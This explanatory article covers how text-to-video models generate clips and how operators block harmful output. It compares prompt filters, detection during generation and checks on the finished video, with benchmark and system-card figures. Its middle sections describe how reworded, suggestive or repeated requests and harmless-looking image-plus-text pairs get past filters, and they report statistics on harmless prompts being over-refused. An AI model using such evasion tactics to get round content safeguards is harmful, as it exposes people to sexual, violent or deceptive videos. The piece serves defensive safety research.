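# Stopping harmful AI video: why blocking prompts fails against reworded requests, and how generation can be halted midway

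## How does a request become a video, and where can it be checked?

A text-to-video model is a machine-learning system that produces a short video from a written description. Companies sell access to such models online, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download and run. A model that can draw a dog in the snow can also draw pornography, gore or a politician in a scene that never happened, so services usually use a prompt filter, which reads each request and blocks it before generation starts if the wording looks harmful. But many different wordings lead to much the same video, so a harmful request can be reworded to pass the filter and still produce the harmful result. The research literature calls such a reworded request a jailbreak prompt.

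Two other safeguards check the video instead of the prompt. An output check uses a classifier to examine the finished video before the user receives it. In-generation detection, a newer method, uses a detector to examine the generator's partial output, and the operator stops the run if the video is turning out harmful. How well this can work depends on what the partial output contains at each moment.

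### From text to frames

CogVideoX, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in 2024, is a convenient model to follow. Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) described its design in detail in *CogVideoX* and published the trained weights, so outsiders can inspect every intermediate number. Larger models have appeared since, but safety researchers still use CogVideoX. Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, built a detector on it and divided the model's process into three stages: input encoding, diffusion and output decoding.

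Suppose a user types "a dog runs through snow". A language model first expands this into a long, detailed description, because CogVideoX, the video model, was trained on long captions and works best with similar text. The video is generated from this description rather than the user's prompt, so an operator has to decide whether to filter the prompt, the description, or both. A text encoder (CogVideoX uses T5) then turns the description into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

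In the second stage, CogVideoX builds the video as a latent, a compressed array of numbers that represents the whole clip, rather than directly in pixels. The compression is 8-fold in height and width and 4-fold in time, with 16 numbers at each position in the latent. A block of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames holds 768 colour values, which the latent represents with 16 numbers, a 48-fold reduction. For a clip of 480 by 720 pixels, each slice of the latent is a grid of 60 by 90.

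At the start, this array holds only random numbers. The diffusion network then removes noise from it in rounds, called denoising steps, until a clean latent remains. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps in their timing tests. In each step, the network processes the entire clip at once, relating every position in every frame to every other position, so the last second of the video forms at the same time as the first.

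In the third stage a decoder, a separate network, turns the clean latent into visible frames.

Yang and colleagues report that the larger version of CogVideoX took 113 seconds to make a six-second clip at 480 by 720 on an H800, a data-centre graphics processor. One denoising pass through the diffusion network at that size took 2.11 seconds, so fifty passes would take about 106 seconds. If both timings describe the same set-up, denoising accounts for nearly all of the wait, and stopping early would cut it short.

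### How noise turns into a picture

The method goes back to image generation. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a network by taking clean images, mixing each with random noise in a known proportion, and having the network predict the noise. Written for a latent, the mixture is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent at timestep $t$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ ("alpha bar") lies between 0 and 1 and sets the proportions of clean latent and noise, so $z_t$ is almost clean when $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. Generation starts at a high timestep, often 1,000, and counts down to 0.

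The sampler (the procedure that runs the network) feeds in the noisy latent, the timestep and the text vectors, and the network predicts the noise. The sampler removes part of that noise, leaving a slightly cleaner latent, and repeats. It doesn't have to go through all 1,000 noise levels. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 steps, because earlier work found that 50 give nearly the quality of 1,000. The paper also relies on a property of DDIM, a common sampler. In its usual setting, DDIM adds no fresh randomness along the way, so for a given prompt the latent at any step already determines the final video, although it is difficult to tell from the latent what that video will show.

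A network trained this way tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for images. During training they dropped the description at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. During generation the network runs both ways at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

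$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{with prompt}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{without prompt}}$$

The setting $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network predicts noise of 0.8 with the prompt and 0.7 without it. At $w = 5$, the guided prediction is 6 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.7 = 1.3, well above both. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), a tutorial, explains that guidance pushes the output away from what the model would have produced without a prompt. The outputs then follow the prompt more closely but vary less. As a side effect, the system separately computes the difference the prompt makes at every step, which is useful for safety work.

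### Estimating the final latent from an unfinished one

The noisy latent itself is a poor thing to inspect. Decoded midway, it looks like static, and the picture seems to emerge from the static all at once near the end. But the mixing formula above has only one unknown left when the network has predicted the noise, so one can solve it for the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

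Here $\hat z_0$ is the estimated clean latent, the model's current prediction of the latent the process will end with. The symbol $\epsilon$ now stands for the predicted noise, or for the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ when guidance is on. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

Suppose one number in the latent has a noisy value of 1.2 and a predicted noise of 0.8 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$. The estimate of its clean value is $(1.2 - \sqrt{0.75} \times 0.8) / \sqrt{0.25}$, or about 1.01.

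The division at the end makes early estimates unreliable. If the network had predicted noise of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimate would have dropped by 0.17. The same 0.1 error moves the estimate by 1.0 at a much noisier step, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, and by 0.05 late in the process, at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$.

CogVideoX needs a slightly different formula because its network predicts $v$, a blend of noise and clean latent, instead of the noise alone. The estimate becomes $\hat z_0 = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, v$. This gives the same result as the noise-prediction formula wherever both apply. However, Yang and colleagues trained the model with a noise schedule that ends in pure noise, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is zero and the noise-prediction formula would divide by zero.

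### Layout first, detail later

Ho and colleagues tracked this estimate during image generation and saw large-scale features appear first and details last. Wang and Vastola explained why in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023). The estimate with the smallest average squared error is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by their probability. Averaging keeps the features these images share and blurs the ones that differ. At the first step, nearly any image is still possible, so the estimate resembles the average picture.

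Their analysis also predicts when each feature should appear. For data that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a feature whose variance across the training data is $\lambda$ enters the estimate at about $\bar\alpha_t = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A feature with a large variance of 9 appears near $\bar\alpha_t = 0.1$, while the latent is still mostly noise, and one with a variance of 1/9 appears near 0.9. In natural images, the broad arrangement of light and dark varies much more than fine texture, so the arrangement appears first. Real images don't follow a single Gaussian, but Wang and Vastola found that the Gaussian solution accurately describes the opening phase of real image generators. When they prompted one for a portrait of an aristocrat, the estimate began as a generic face shape and then gained blobs for hair and body. One blob above the face later turned into a hat. Because early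 shapes can change meaning in this way, a detector that reads early estimates will sometimes judge a shape that has not settled yet.

In *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps*, Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava (2025) tested whether the same order holds for video, where motion matters too, using CogVideoX and two older models. They took 76 existing videos, ran the process backwards to recover the noise behind each one, and regenerated the videos while naming a different subject in the prompt for part of the run. When they switched the subject from the start, the motion drifted from the original, even though the prompt still described the same motion. When they switched it later, the appearance changed but the motion mostly stayed the same. They put the boundary between timesteps 900 and 700 in a countdown from 1,000, or 10 to 30 per cent of the way through. In follow-up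 tests, they centred the range on 900 for CogVideoX and on 700 for the older two models.

Other studies find the same order but different timings. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) places motion planning in the first 10 per cent of steps. *Beyond the Golden Data* (2026) shows that motion and composition form while noise is high, and texture follows as it falls. *FreeViS* (2025) finds that in an image-to-video version of Wan, another family of models, the layout is not largely settled until about the 20th step. The timings differ partly because the models differ and partly because motion and layout are different things to measure. Newer designs build in the division between noisy and cleaner steps. Wan2.2, for example, uses a separate network for each, according to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025).

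None of these studies measured harm, but they suggest that harm in the composition or the movement of bodies should be detectable within a modest number of steps. If the harm depends on a detail, such as whose face it is or which symbol is on a flag, it may not be detectable until much later.

The process described so far finishes the whole clip at once. A streaming generator instead runs its denoising steps on a short run of frames, called a chunk, shows that chunk, and then generates the next one using the earlier frames as context. The estimate can sharpen in the same way within each chunk, but viewers start watching before the rest of the video has been generated.

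### Before, during and after

Before generation, a check can use only the text, whether as the typed request, the expanded version, or the vectors from the text encoder. The check takes little compute, and refusing a request at this point saves all the compute needed to generate the video. However, it cannot take into account the random starting latent. The same description can lead to many videos, and a check on the text cannot distinguish between them.

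During generation, a detector can read the noisy latent, the estimated clean latent, the difference between the guided and unguided predictions, and the internal activity of the network. These describe the video being generated, however the user worded the request, but they are blurry, especially at early steps. Latent Variable Defense, the method of Pang and colleagues, uses estimated clean latents from the early steps. Khatri and Prabhu read the latent at the last denoising step, just before the decoder runs. By then the content is complete, but stopping saves only the computation needed for decoding. Either way, the detector needs access to the inside of the model, which the model's operator has and an ordinary customer does not.

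An output check runs after generation, so it can examine the finished frames in full detail, and an operator can use a classifier that doesn't depend on the generator. But by then the model has done all the computing for the video, even if the video is then blocked. For MagicTime, one of the models that Pang and colleagues tested, this took about 85 seconds per video.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests ask for something harmful. Generators don't always produce what was requested, and 20 of those 100 requests would result in harmless videos. That leaves 80 harmful videos and 920 harmless ones.

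Suppose the detector flags 72 of the 80 harmful videos and 46 of the 920 harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of harmful videos that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless videos that it flags, is 5 per cent. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, the share of harmless videos that pass, which is 100 per cent minus the false positive rate, or 95 per cent here.

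Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that pass the safeguards and yield a harmful video. Out of 100 harmful requests, eight led to a harmful video that reached a user, so the rate is 8 per cent. Without the detector it would have been 80 per cent, because the generator failed to produce a harmful video for 20 of the requests. A low rate can therefore reflect a poor generator as well as a good safeguard. Research on image generators also uses a bypass rate, which counts the prompts that get past a filter, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

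In the example, 46 of the detector's 118 flags were wrong, about 39 per cent, despite a false positive rate of only 5 per cent, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones. Pang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a service with few harmful requests would see a larger share of false alarms among its flags than such a test produces.

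### What counts as harmful

All of these rates depend on which videos researchers count as harmful, and researchers decide this differently. Pang and colleagues derived their categories from generated videos. They gave MagicTime prompts from earlier collections of unsafe image prompts and grouped the resulting videos by visual similarity. Three of them then described each group, agreeing poorly at first (0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) and well after discussion (0.83). They settled on five categories: distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political.

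Paid volunteers then judged 2,112 videos, and 937 went into the final set as unsafe. One video can belong to several categories. Of the 937, 590 counted as distorted or weird, 579 as terrifying, 445 as pornographic, 204 as violent or bloody, and 39 as political. Many services would not ban the largest category, because a malformed face is unpleasant but doesn't usually break a rule. Political videos worry governments a good deal, but 39 examples are few to train on.

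One of the prompt collections that Pang and colleagues drew on, made for image generators, had used seven categories rather than five. Khatri and Prabhu use only one category, adult content. Their collection has 11,039 clips, with harmful examples taken from real videos on adult websites and harmless ones from YouTube. It has no labels for violence or politics, so a high score on it is evidence that a detector can recognize pornography, but not evidence of how it would handle a beheading.

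## Why does blocking harmful prompts fail against reworded requests?

What makes a video pornographic or violent is what appears on screen, but a prompt filter has to judge the video before it exists. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, a paper about a defence for text-to-video models, define harm in a way that makes the gap easy to see. They treat a video as a series of frames, $v_1$ to $v_T$, and call it unsafe if either of these two quantities equals 1:

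$$R_{\text{stat}} = \max_{t}\, S_{\text{stat}}(v_t) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{dyn}} = \max_{t_1 \le t_2}\, S_{\text{dyn}}(v_{t_1:t_2})$$

$S_{\text{stat}}$ is a yes-or-no judgement of a single frame, and $S_{\text{dyn}}$ is the same kind of judgement of a run of frames. Because of the maximum, one bad frame or one bad run is enough for the video to count as harmful, and neither formula includes the prompt.

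A video depends on the random starting latent as well as the prompt, so a filter that sees only the prompt can't reliably predict the result, though for blunt requests it mostly can. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful video from 3 out of 10 starting latents. If the filter blocks the prompt, it refuses seven harmless videos for every three harmful ones, and if it passes the prompt, the harmful ones get made.

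### Many wordings lead to the same video

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist of forbidden words. Others use a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Zou and colleagues point out that most of these checks come from image generation with little adaptation, and that they react to which words the text contains.

If a description has ten phrases, and each phrase has two alternatives that would leave the picture much the same, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to word one scene. The operator needs to catch all of them, because a user needs only one that passes. A trained classifier does better than a list because it generalizes from its examples, but it becomes less reliable as the wording moves away from them. The video model has learned from an enormous range of captions, so it may well respond to a phrasing that the filter's training set never covered. Different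 things can also look alike on screen, so an innocent description can produce a picture similar to one from a harmful description.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes deliberate tests of how phrasing affected the safeguards on Sora, the company's first video product. Between September and December 2024, external testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI was still adjusting those safeguards. They found that placing a request in certain kinds of setting weakened the protection against sexual content until OpenAI added further measures. Suggestive and figurative language also got around parts of the safeguards, because the model inferred what the text did not state. This is good evidence that phrasing mattered, but the system card doesn't give a success rate, so we can't tell how often a typical rewording worked.

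Blocking a wording after someone discovers it may not be enough either. According to Nairametrics, the BBC reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had blocked a type of prompt that made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualized images (not videos), but that researchers from the security firm Mindgard got past the block with small changes.

### The generator fills in what the text leaves unsaid

A prompt of a dozen words leaves out most details of a video, such as faces, clothes, lighting and what happens from one second to the next. The model fills these in from patterns in its training data, and the details it adds can be the harmful part. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported such a case with still images, in which Mindgard's researchers got sexual and violent pictures from the chatbot Grok with a prompt that never explicitly requested them.

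A video model also has to supply events that the prompt doesn't describe. Zou and colleagues give the example of a prompt about two men in a heated argument. The prompt mentions no violence, so a word filter would pass it. But the model has to fill several seconds with believable motion, and arguments in its training videos may often turn into fights, so it may show the men fighting. Zou and colleagues call this temporally emergent risk. It can affect users who only wanted a quarrel, so it is a problem even for a service where nobody tries to evade the filter.

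TrajShield addresses the weakness of word lists by using a language model to predict where a scene, such as a heated argument, might lead. Before generation starts, the language model writes out a likely beginning, middle and end for the scene and rates each stage for risk. But the forecast comes from a different model than the video does, and it describes a likely course of events rather than the one that will follow from the video's particular starting latent. If the language model treats every argument as a future fight, the service will refuse or rewrite a lot of ordinary drama.

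### Harm can come from the order of events

Sometimes no phrase in the request is harmful and no frame in the video is either, but the sequence is. Miao, Zhu and colleagues, in *T2VSafetyBench*, were the first to build a broad safety test for text-to-video models that included this kind of harm. They presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, after surveying dozens of safety practitioners and reading the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The benchmark has 14 categories in four groups:

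| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Content | pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content |
| Law and rights | public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, copyright and trademark |
| Society | illegal activities, misinformation |
| Time | sequential action, dynamic variation, coherent context |

Sequential action covers movements that look innocent in any single frame but not in sequence. Dynamic variation covers an object or person that changes into something unsafe. Coherent context covers elements, such as subtitles, that become harmful when the viewer connects them over time.

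The full set has 5,151 prompts. Miao and colleagues took 2,841 from four existing collections or wrote them to match unsafe pictures in those collections. GPT-4 generated another 1,558, and automated methods for getting past safeguards produced the remaining 752. To limit the cost, they used only 689 prompts and generated one video per prompt with each of nine models. GPT-4o judged one frame per second of each video, and 60 volunteers watched the full videos, at least three per video. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a video the volunteers judged unsafe. The time-related column is a plain average of the three time categories.

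| Model | Pornography | Borderline pornography | Time-related | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 29.4% | 49.1% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Gen3 | 0.0% | 23.6% | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 0.0% | 3.6% | 41.7% | 50.5% |
| Kling | 4.7% | 18.2% | 28.0% | 27.2% |
| Ying | 5.9% | 30.9% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| Vidu | 3.5% | 21.8% | 47.1% | 35.2% |
| Luma | 7.1% | 60.0% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
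| Open-Sora 1.1 | 44.7% | 49.1% | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | 19.7% | 24.0% | 12.2% | 18.9% |

Miao and colleagues attribute Pika's high rate for pornography to its safeguards, which made only a preliminary check of the input text. Gen3 and Stable Video Diffusion, which also examined the finished video, let no pornography through. This comparison is consistent with the argument against relying on prompt filters, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways and the researchers were inferring from the outside how commercial systems worked.

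As the second column shows, Luma's rate rose from 7 to 60 per cent and Ying's from 6 to 31 when the requests moved from explicit to suggestive. Some services may allow suggestive material on purpose, so not all of this is filter failure. But we would expect such a rise if safeguards depended on how explicit a request was.

Checking the text of prompts seems to have worked in one case. Only 3.3 per cent of politically sensitive prompts led to an unsafe video on Kling, compared with 43.3 per cent on Gen3, and Miao and colleagues credit a text detector that picked out political keywords. Keyword filters may work unusually well for politics because it is hard to request a video about a particular politician or event without naming it. Requests for violent videos don't depend on names in that way, and 31 per cent of them led to an unsafe video on Kling.

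The time-related rates were high for nearly every model. Among the commercial ones, Pika, Ying and Vidu did worst. Miao and colleagues attribute this to their being better at continuous movement and transformation, which let them carry out harmful sequences that the others bungled. GPT-4o was also worse at judging such sequences. Its scores had a correlation above 0.75 with the volunteers' in most categories but only 0.63 for coherent context, where the harm lies between the frames it sampled.

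A model's ability also explains what the paper calls a trade-off between usability and safety. Miao and colleagues use the phrase to mean that a weak model is safe by accident, not that filters refuse too much. Open-Sora-Plan had no means of detecting sexual content and still had the lowest overall rate in the table. Many of its public figures were unrecognizable, and it often missed implied sexual meanings. Miao and colleagues concluded that risks would grow as models improved.

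Those nine models are now old, and two things have changed since. First, Zou and colleagues tested six models with the same 14 categories, but studied harm that the model adds by itself rather than harm that a prompt spreads across several moments. Many of the time-related prompts from 2024 state the whole sequence, so a filter that understood the order of events could in principle work out the result. If the model adds the harmful ending, the prompt contains no such sequence for a filter to understand. Second, many services now accept a picture along with the text.

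### An uploaded image can carry what the text omits

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks for a video of the two people in it hugging. The request is harmless if the photograph is a family picture. If it shows two rival presidential candidates, the result is a realistic video of an event that never happened. The text is the same in both cases, and an image filter would allow either photograph.

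In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) test such combinations with 392 pairs of starting frames and written instructions, in ten categories including self-harm, animal cruelty, privacy and misinformation. They searched image and video collections for harmless frames that could lead to something harmful, had GPT-4 write an instruction for each, and then corrected the instructions by hand. For categories that need two people, such as violence, they cut single figures out of separate pictures and pasted them onto a shared background.

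They ran the pairs on three open models and two commercial ones, and GPT-4o scored the videos for unsafety, where higher is worse. CogVideoX had the highest average, 44.5, and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo the lowest, 17.1. The same two models also ranked first and last on a separate measure of how well the video followed the instruction, at 66.8 and 46.9. So the explanation from 2024 still accounts for part of the difference, since a model that can't follow an instruction can't follow a harmful one. Gen-3 Turbo and Kling also had filters that rejected some of the pairs outright, so their scores are lower partly because of deliberate safeguards. All five models were already dated when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

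Ma and colleagues tested two filters, giving the instructions to LLaMA-Guard, a text classifier, and the starting frames to LLaVA-Guard, an image classifier. They report a failure rate of 80 per cent for seven of the ten categories. The filters did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text filter was the more effective of the two because the instruction itself often revealed the harm. For instance, a picture of hands beside a knife could open a cooking video or a self-harm video, and the text determines which. Because some of the benchmark's instructions are plainly harmful when read alone, the text filter looks better than it would on the combinations that motivated the work, in which each part is innocent but the result is harmful.

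Ma and colleagues also applied two published rewording methods to the self-harm instructions. The share that the text filter caught fell from 35 per cent to 9 per cent with one method and 13 per cent with the other. The bypass rate would be the same for both video models, but the effect on their videos differed. CogVideoX followed the reworded text less well, so its videos were less harmful, and its unsafety score dropped from 70.8 to 32.0 and 40.5. Open-Sora-Plan's score barely changed, from 36.4 to 37.7 and 34.4.

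This cause of failure has the most obvious fix, which is to check the text and the image together. OpenAI's 2024 system card describes a filter of this kind for Sora. A customized GPT model receives the prompt, any uploads and the output in one call, so it can detect harmful combinations. SafeGen-Bench tested only filters that read either the text or the image. Even a joint check can't predict everything the video model will add, but it would cover both the candidates' faces and the instruction to hug.

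### A stricter filter refuses more harmless requests

An operator who learns that reworded requests are getting through can lower the threshold at which the filter blocks, but the filter will then also block more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often image generators refuse such harmless requests. They assembled harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, and paired them with openly harmful versions. The following table shows how often each system refused, on about 1,800 prompts of each kind (fewer for the DALL-E 3 website, which the researchers tested by hand).

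| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The two DALL-E rows give the most useful comparison because they share the same generator. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website used the same filters as the developer interface, but with stricter settings. If so, the stricter settings stopped another 19 of every hundred harmful prompts and refused another 33 of every hundred harmless ones.

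Refusing more harmful prompts doesn't always mean refusing more harmless ones. DALL-E 3's developer interface refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this balance to a text filter based on a language model. In the category of illegal activities, however, FLUX1.1 Pro and the DALL-E 3 website refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the safeguards were responding to meaning.

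These percentages overstate how often ordinary users get refused, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, to get difficult cases. The figures also cover each system's safeguards as a whole, which for FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion meant a check on the finished picture. The study deliberately left out reworded requests, where the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is probably worse. A stricter filter can detect an openly harmful prompt by its vocabulary, which differs from that of most harmless prompts. A reworded request is designed to resemble harmless text, so any threshold low enough to catch it will also block many people who meant exactly what they wrote.

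### Repeated attempts

Even a filter that stops most rewordings has to stop them again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single attempt fails 95 per cent of the time. Twenty attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. That chance passes one half at the 14th attempt. If the operator improves the filter until only 1 per cent of rewordings succeed, it passes one half at the 69th. A person could still send 69 short messages in an afternoon, and a program could send them much faster. OpenAI's own test of Sora's input checks, on about 200 prohibited requests for nudity or suggestive content, implies that 2.75 per cent got past them. At that rate, the chance that at least one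 of 20 independent requests gets past the input stage is 43 per cent.

The 64 per cent figure assumes that attempts are independent, and the true chance could be higher or lower. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average over topics, and the filter always misses one topic in 20 and never misses the others. Then a user with a randomly chosen topic has a 5 per cent chance of success whether they make one attempt or 20. Real filters lie somewhere between this case and full independence, because rewordings of one idea are similar and tend to be blocked or missed together. For a topic that the filter recognizes well, 64 per cent is far too high.

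OpenAI's testers, however, improved their chances by learning over many attempts which words set off a refusal and changing their phrasing. If the chance of success starts at 5 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, 20 attempts give about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. The testers also used the most worrying video they had obtained as the starting material for further requests, and in this way they reached prohibited content that no single prompt had produced.

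If a prompt filter always gives the same answer to the same text, a wording that passes once will pass every time. The generator starts from new random numbers on each run, so repeating the prompt can produce a harmful video even if the first one was harmless. The prompt from earlier turns out harmful in 3 runs out of 10, so three runs give a 66 per cent chance of at least one harmful video.

Operators can limit the number of attempts. OpenAI says that it monitors patterns of use and penalizes users who break its rules. Suspending an account after five refusals reduces the number of attempts, $n$, but leaves each attempt's chance of success, $p$, unchanged. If $p$ is 5 per cent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 per cent with five attempts, compared with 64 per cent with twenty. But someone with several accounts gets five attempts on each, and the limit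 doesn't work for a model that runs on the user's own computer, because there is no account to suspend.

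## What do checks on the finished video add, and what do they leave unsolved?

Rewording a request doesn't help against a check on the finished video unless it also makes the video look different. The check can also catch harm that the model added without being asked. OpenAI used both prompt filters and output checks on Sora 2, the model for video with sound that it released in September 2025.

### The checks on Sora 2

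According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), text and image classifiers examined each request and could block it before generation. If the request passed, Sora 2 made the video, and further checks covered its frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. These checks included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a model OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to both text and images.

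The transcript matters because a speaker can make threats or recite propaganda over an innocent picture. But it records only words, not screams or gunshots. OpenAI acknowledged in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that perfect protection was difficult for audio.

To test the output checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to get harmful videos. It ran them through a version of Sora 2 that complied with every request, graded the results, and measured the share of harmful videos the checks blocked and the share of harmless ones they let through. The right-hand column below shows the share of harmless videos blocked, calculated as 100 per cent minus the share let through.

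| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

The checks missed about one violent video in 20. They missed almost no self-harm videos, but they also blocked a larger share of harmless videos in that category than in any other, as we would expect from a stricter threshold. If one video in 100 on a service were violent, checks with the same error rates as those for violence would block about three harmless videos for every violent one they stopped.

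OpenAI ran this test itself and didn't publish the number of videos in each category. The harmless videos apparently came from the same adversarial prompts, so the checks may block fewer of the harmless videos that ordinary users request.

Nobody can now repeat the test on the public Sora app, because OpenAI closed the app and website on April 26, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the decision in March and noted that Sora was using a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24, 2026 as the closing date for the developer interface.

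### How much each layer catches

The Sora 2 figures don't show how many of the harmful videos a prompt filter would have stopped anyway. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives that comparison for still images. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them in instant mode and in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can search the web before it draws. Thinking mode produced few harmful images, so OpenAI ran the prompts again to get a larger sample.

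A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted the image as harmful if the judgements agreed. For each harmful image, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer would have blocked the request and whether the image layer would have blocked the result. "Caught only by the prompt layer" means the image layer would have let the image through.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
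| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7% of all images) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3% of harmful images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

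Adding the image layer to the prompt layer cut the number of harmful images that would have reached users from 156 to 27 in instant mode and from 242 to 58 in thinking mode. The image layer caught more than the prompt layer in both modes, but the prompt layer caught some images that the image layer missed.

Two layers work best together when they miss different things, and the prompt and image layers mostly did. In instant mode, the prompt layer caught 77 per cent of all harmful images and 69 per cent of those the image layer missed. In thinking mode, it caught 48 and 46 per cent, respectively.

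The combined rates overstate the protection against someone who keeps rewording a request until the prompt layer passes it, because only the image layer can then block the result. Among harmful images whose prompts had passed, the image layer missed 27 of 156 in instant mode, or 17 per cent, and 58 of 242 in thinking mode, or 24 per cent. The miss rate might be higher or lower for requests tuned against the filter.

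OpenAI instead stresses that in each mode, about 99 per cent of the images were either harmless or caught by one of the layers. Thinking mode reached this figure despite weaker detection because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it made fewer harmful ones. The harmful images it still made may also have been harder to recognize.

These are the company's own figures, and they cover images, not video. If the grading model and the safety layers all miss the same harmful images, the table doesn't count those images. It also doesn't show how many harmless images the layers would have blocked.

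OpenAI changed the checks for its next image product, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). Language models now apply the policies to the request, and a new check examines uploaded pictures and prompts together to detect harmful edits. This time OpenAI reported only final outcomes, so we can't tell whether each layer's contribution changed. The two versions of the new model showed users an unsafe image for 1.09 and 1.41 per cent of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0 on the same test. None of these differences was statistically significant.

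The results varied a lot by category. For sexual content, the safeguards on the better-performing version blocked 89.1 per cent of prompts and let through an unsafe image for 0.52 per cent. For wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2 per cent and let through an unsafe image for 2.86 per cent. If every blocked prompt would have produced a harmful image, the safeguards missed 22 per cent of the harmful images about wrongdoing and less than 1 per cent of the sexual ones. Nudity is visible in the image, but whether an image helps someone commit a crime can depend on how it will be used.

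### How a video guard model works

A video contains far more data than a picture, so a check can examine only part of it. A guard model, which is a language model that can also process images, compares selected frames with a written safety policy. One well-documented example is SafeWatch (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), which is built on InternVL2-8B, a general-purpose model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

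SafeWatch first uses a small network to divide the video into events, then takes one frame from each. This takes less computation than reading every frame, and Chen and colleagues argue that it is less likely to miss something important than taking frames at fixed intervals. An image encoder then turns each selected frame into a few hundred vectors, each representing a patch of the picture.

The operator supplies the rules as separate policies, for instance one for violence and one for sexual content. Language models can give more weight to a rule because of where it appears in a long list, so SafeWatch processes the policies in parallel, as if they all occupied the same position. It then scores how relevant each patch is to each policy:

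$$r_{ij} = \frac{Q_i K_j}{\sum_k Q_k K_j}$$

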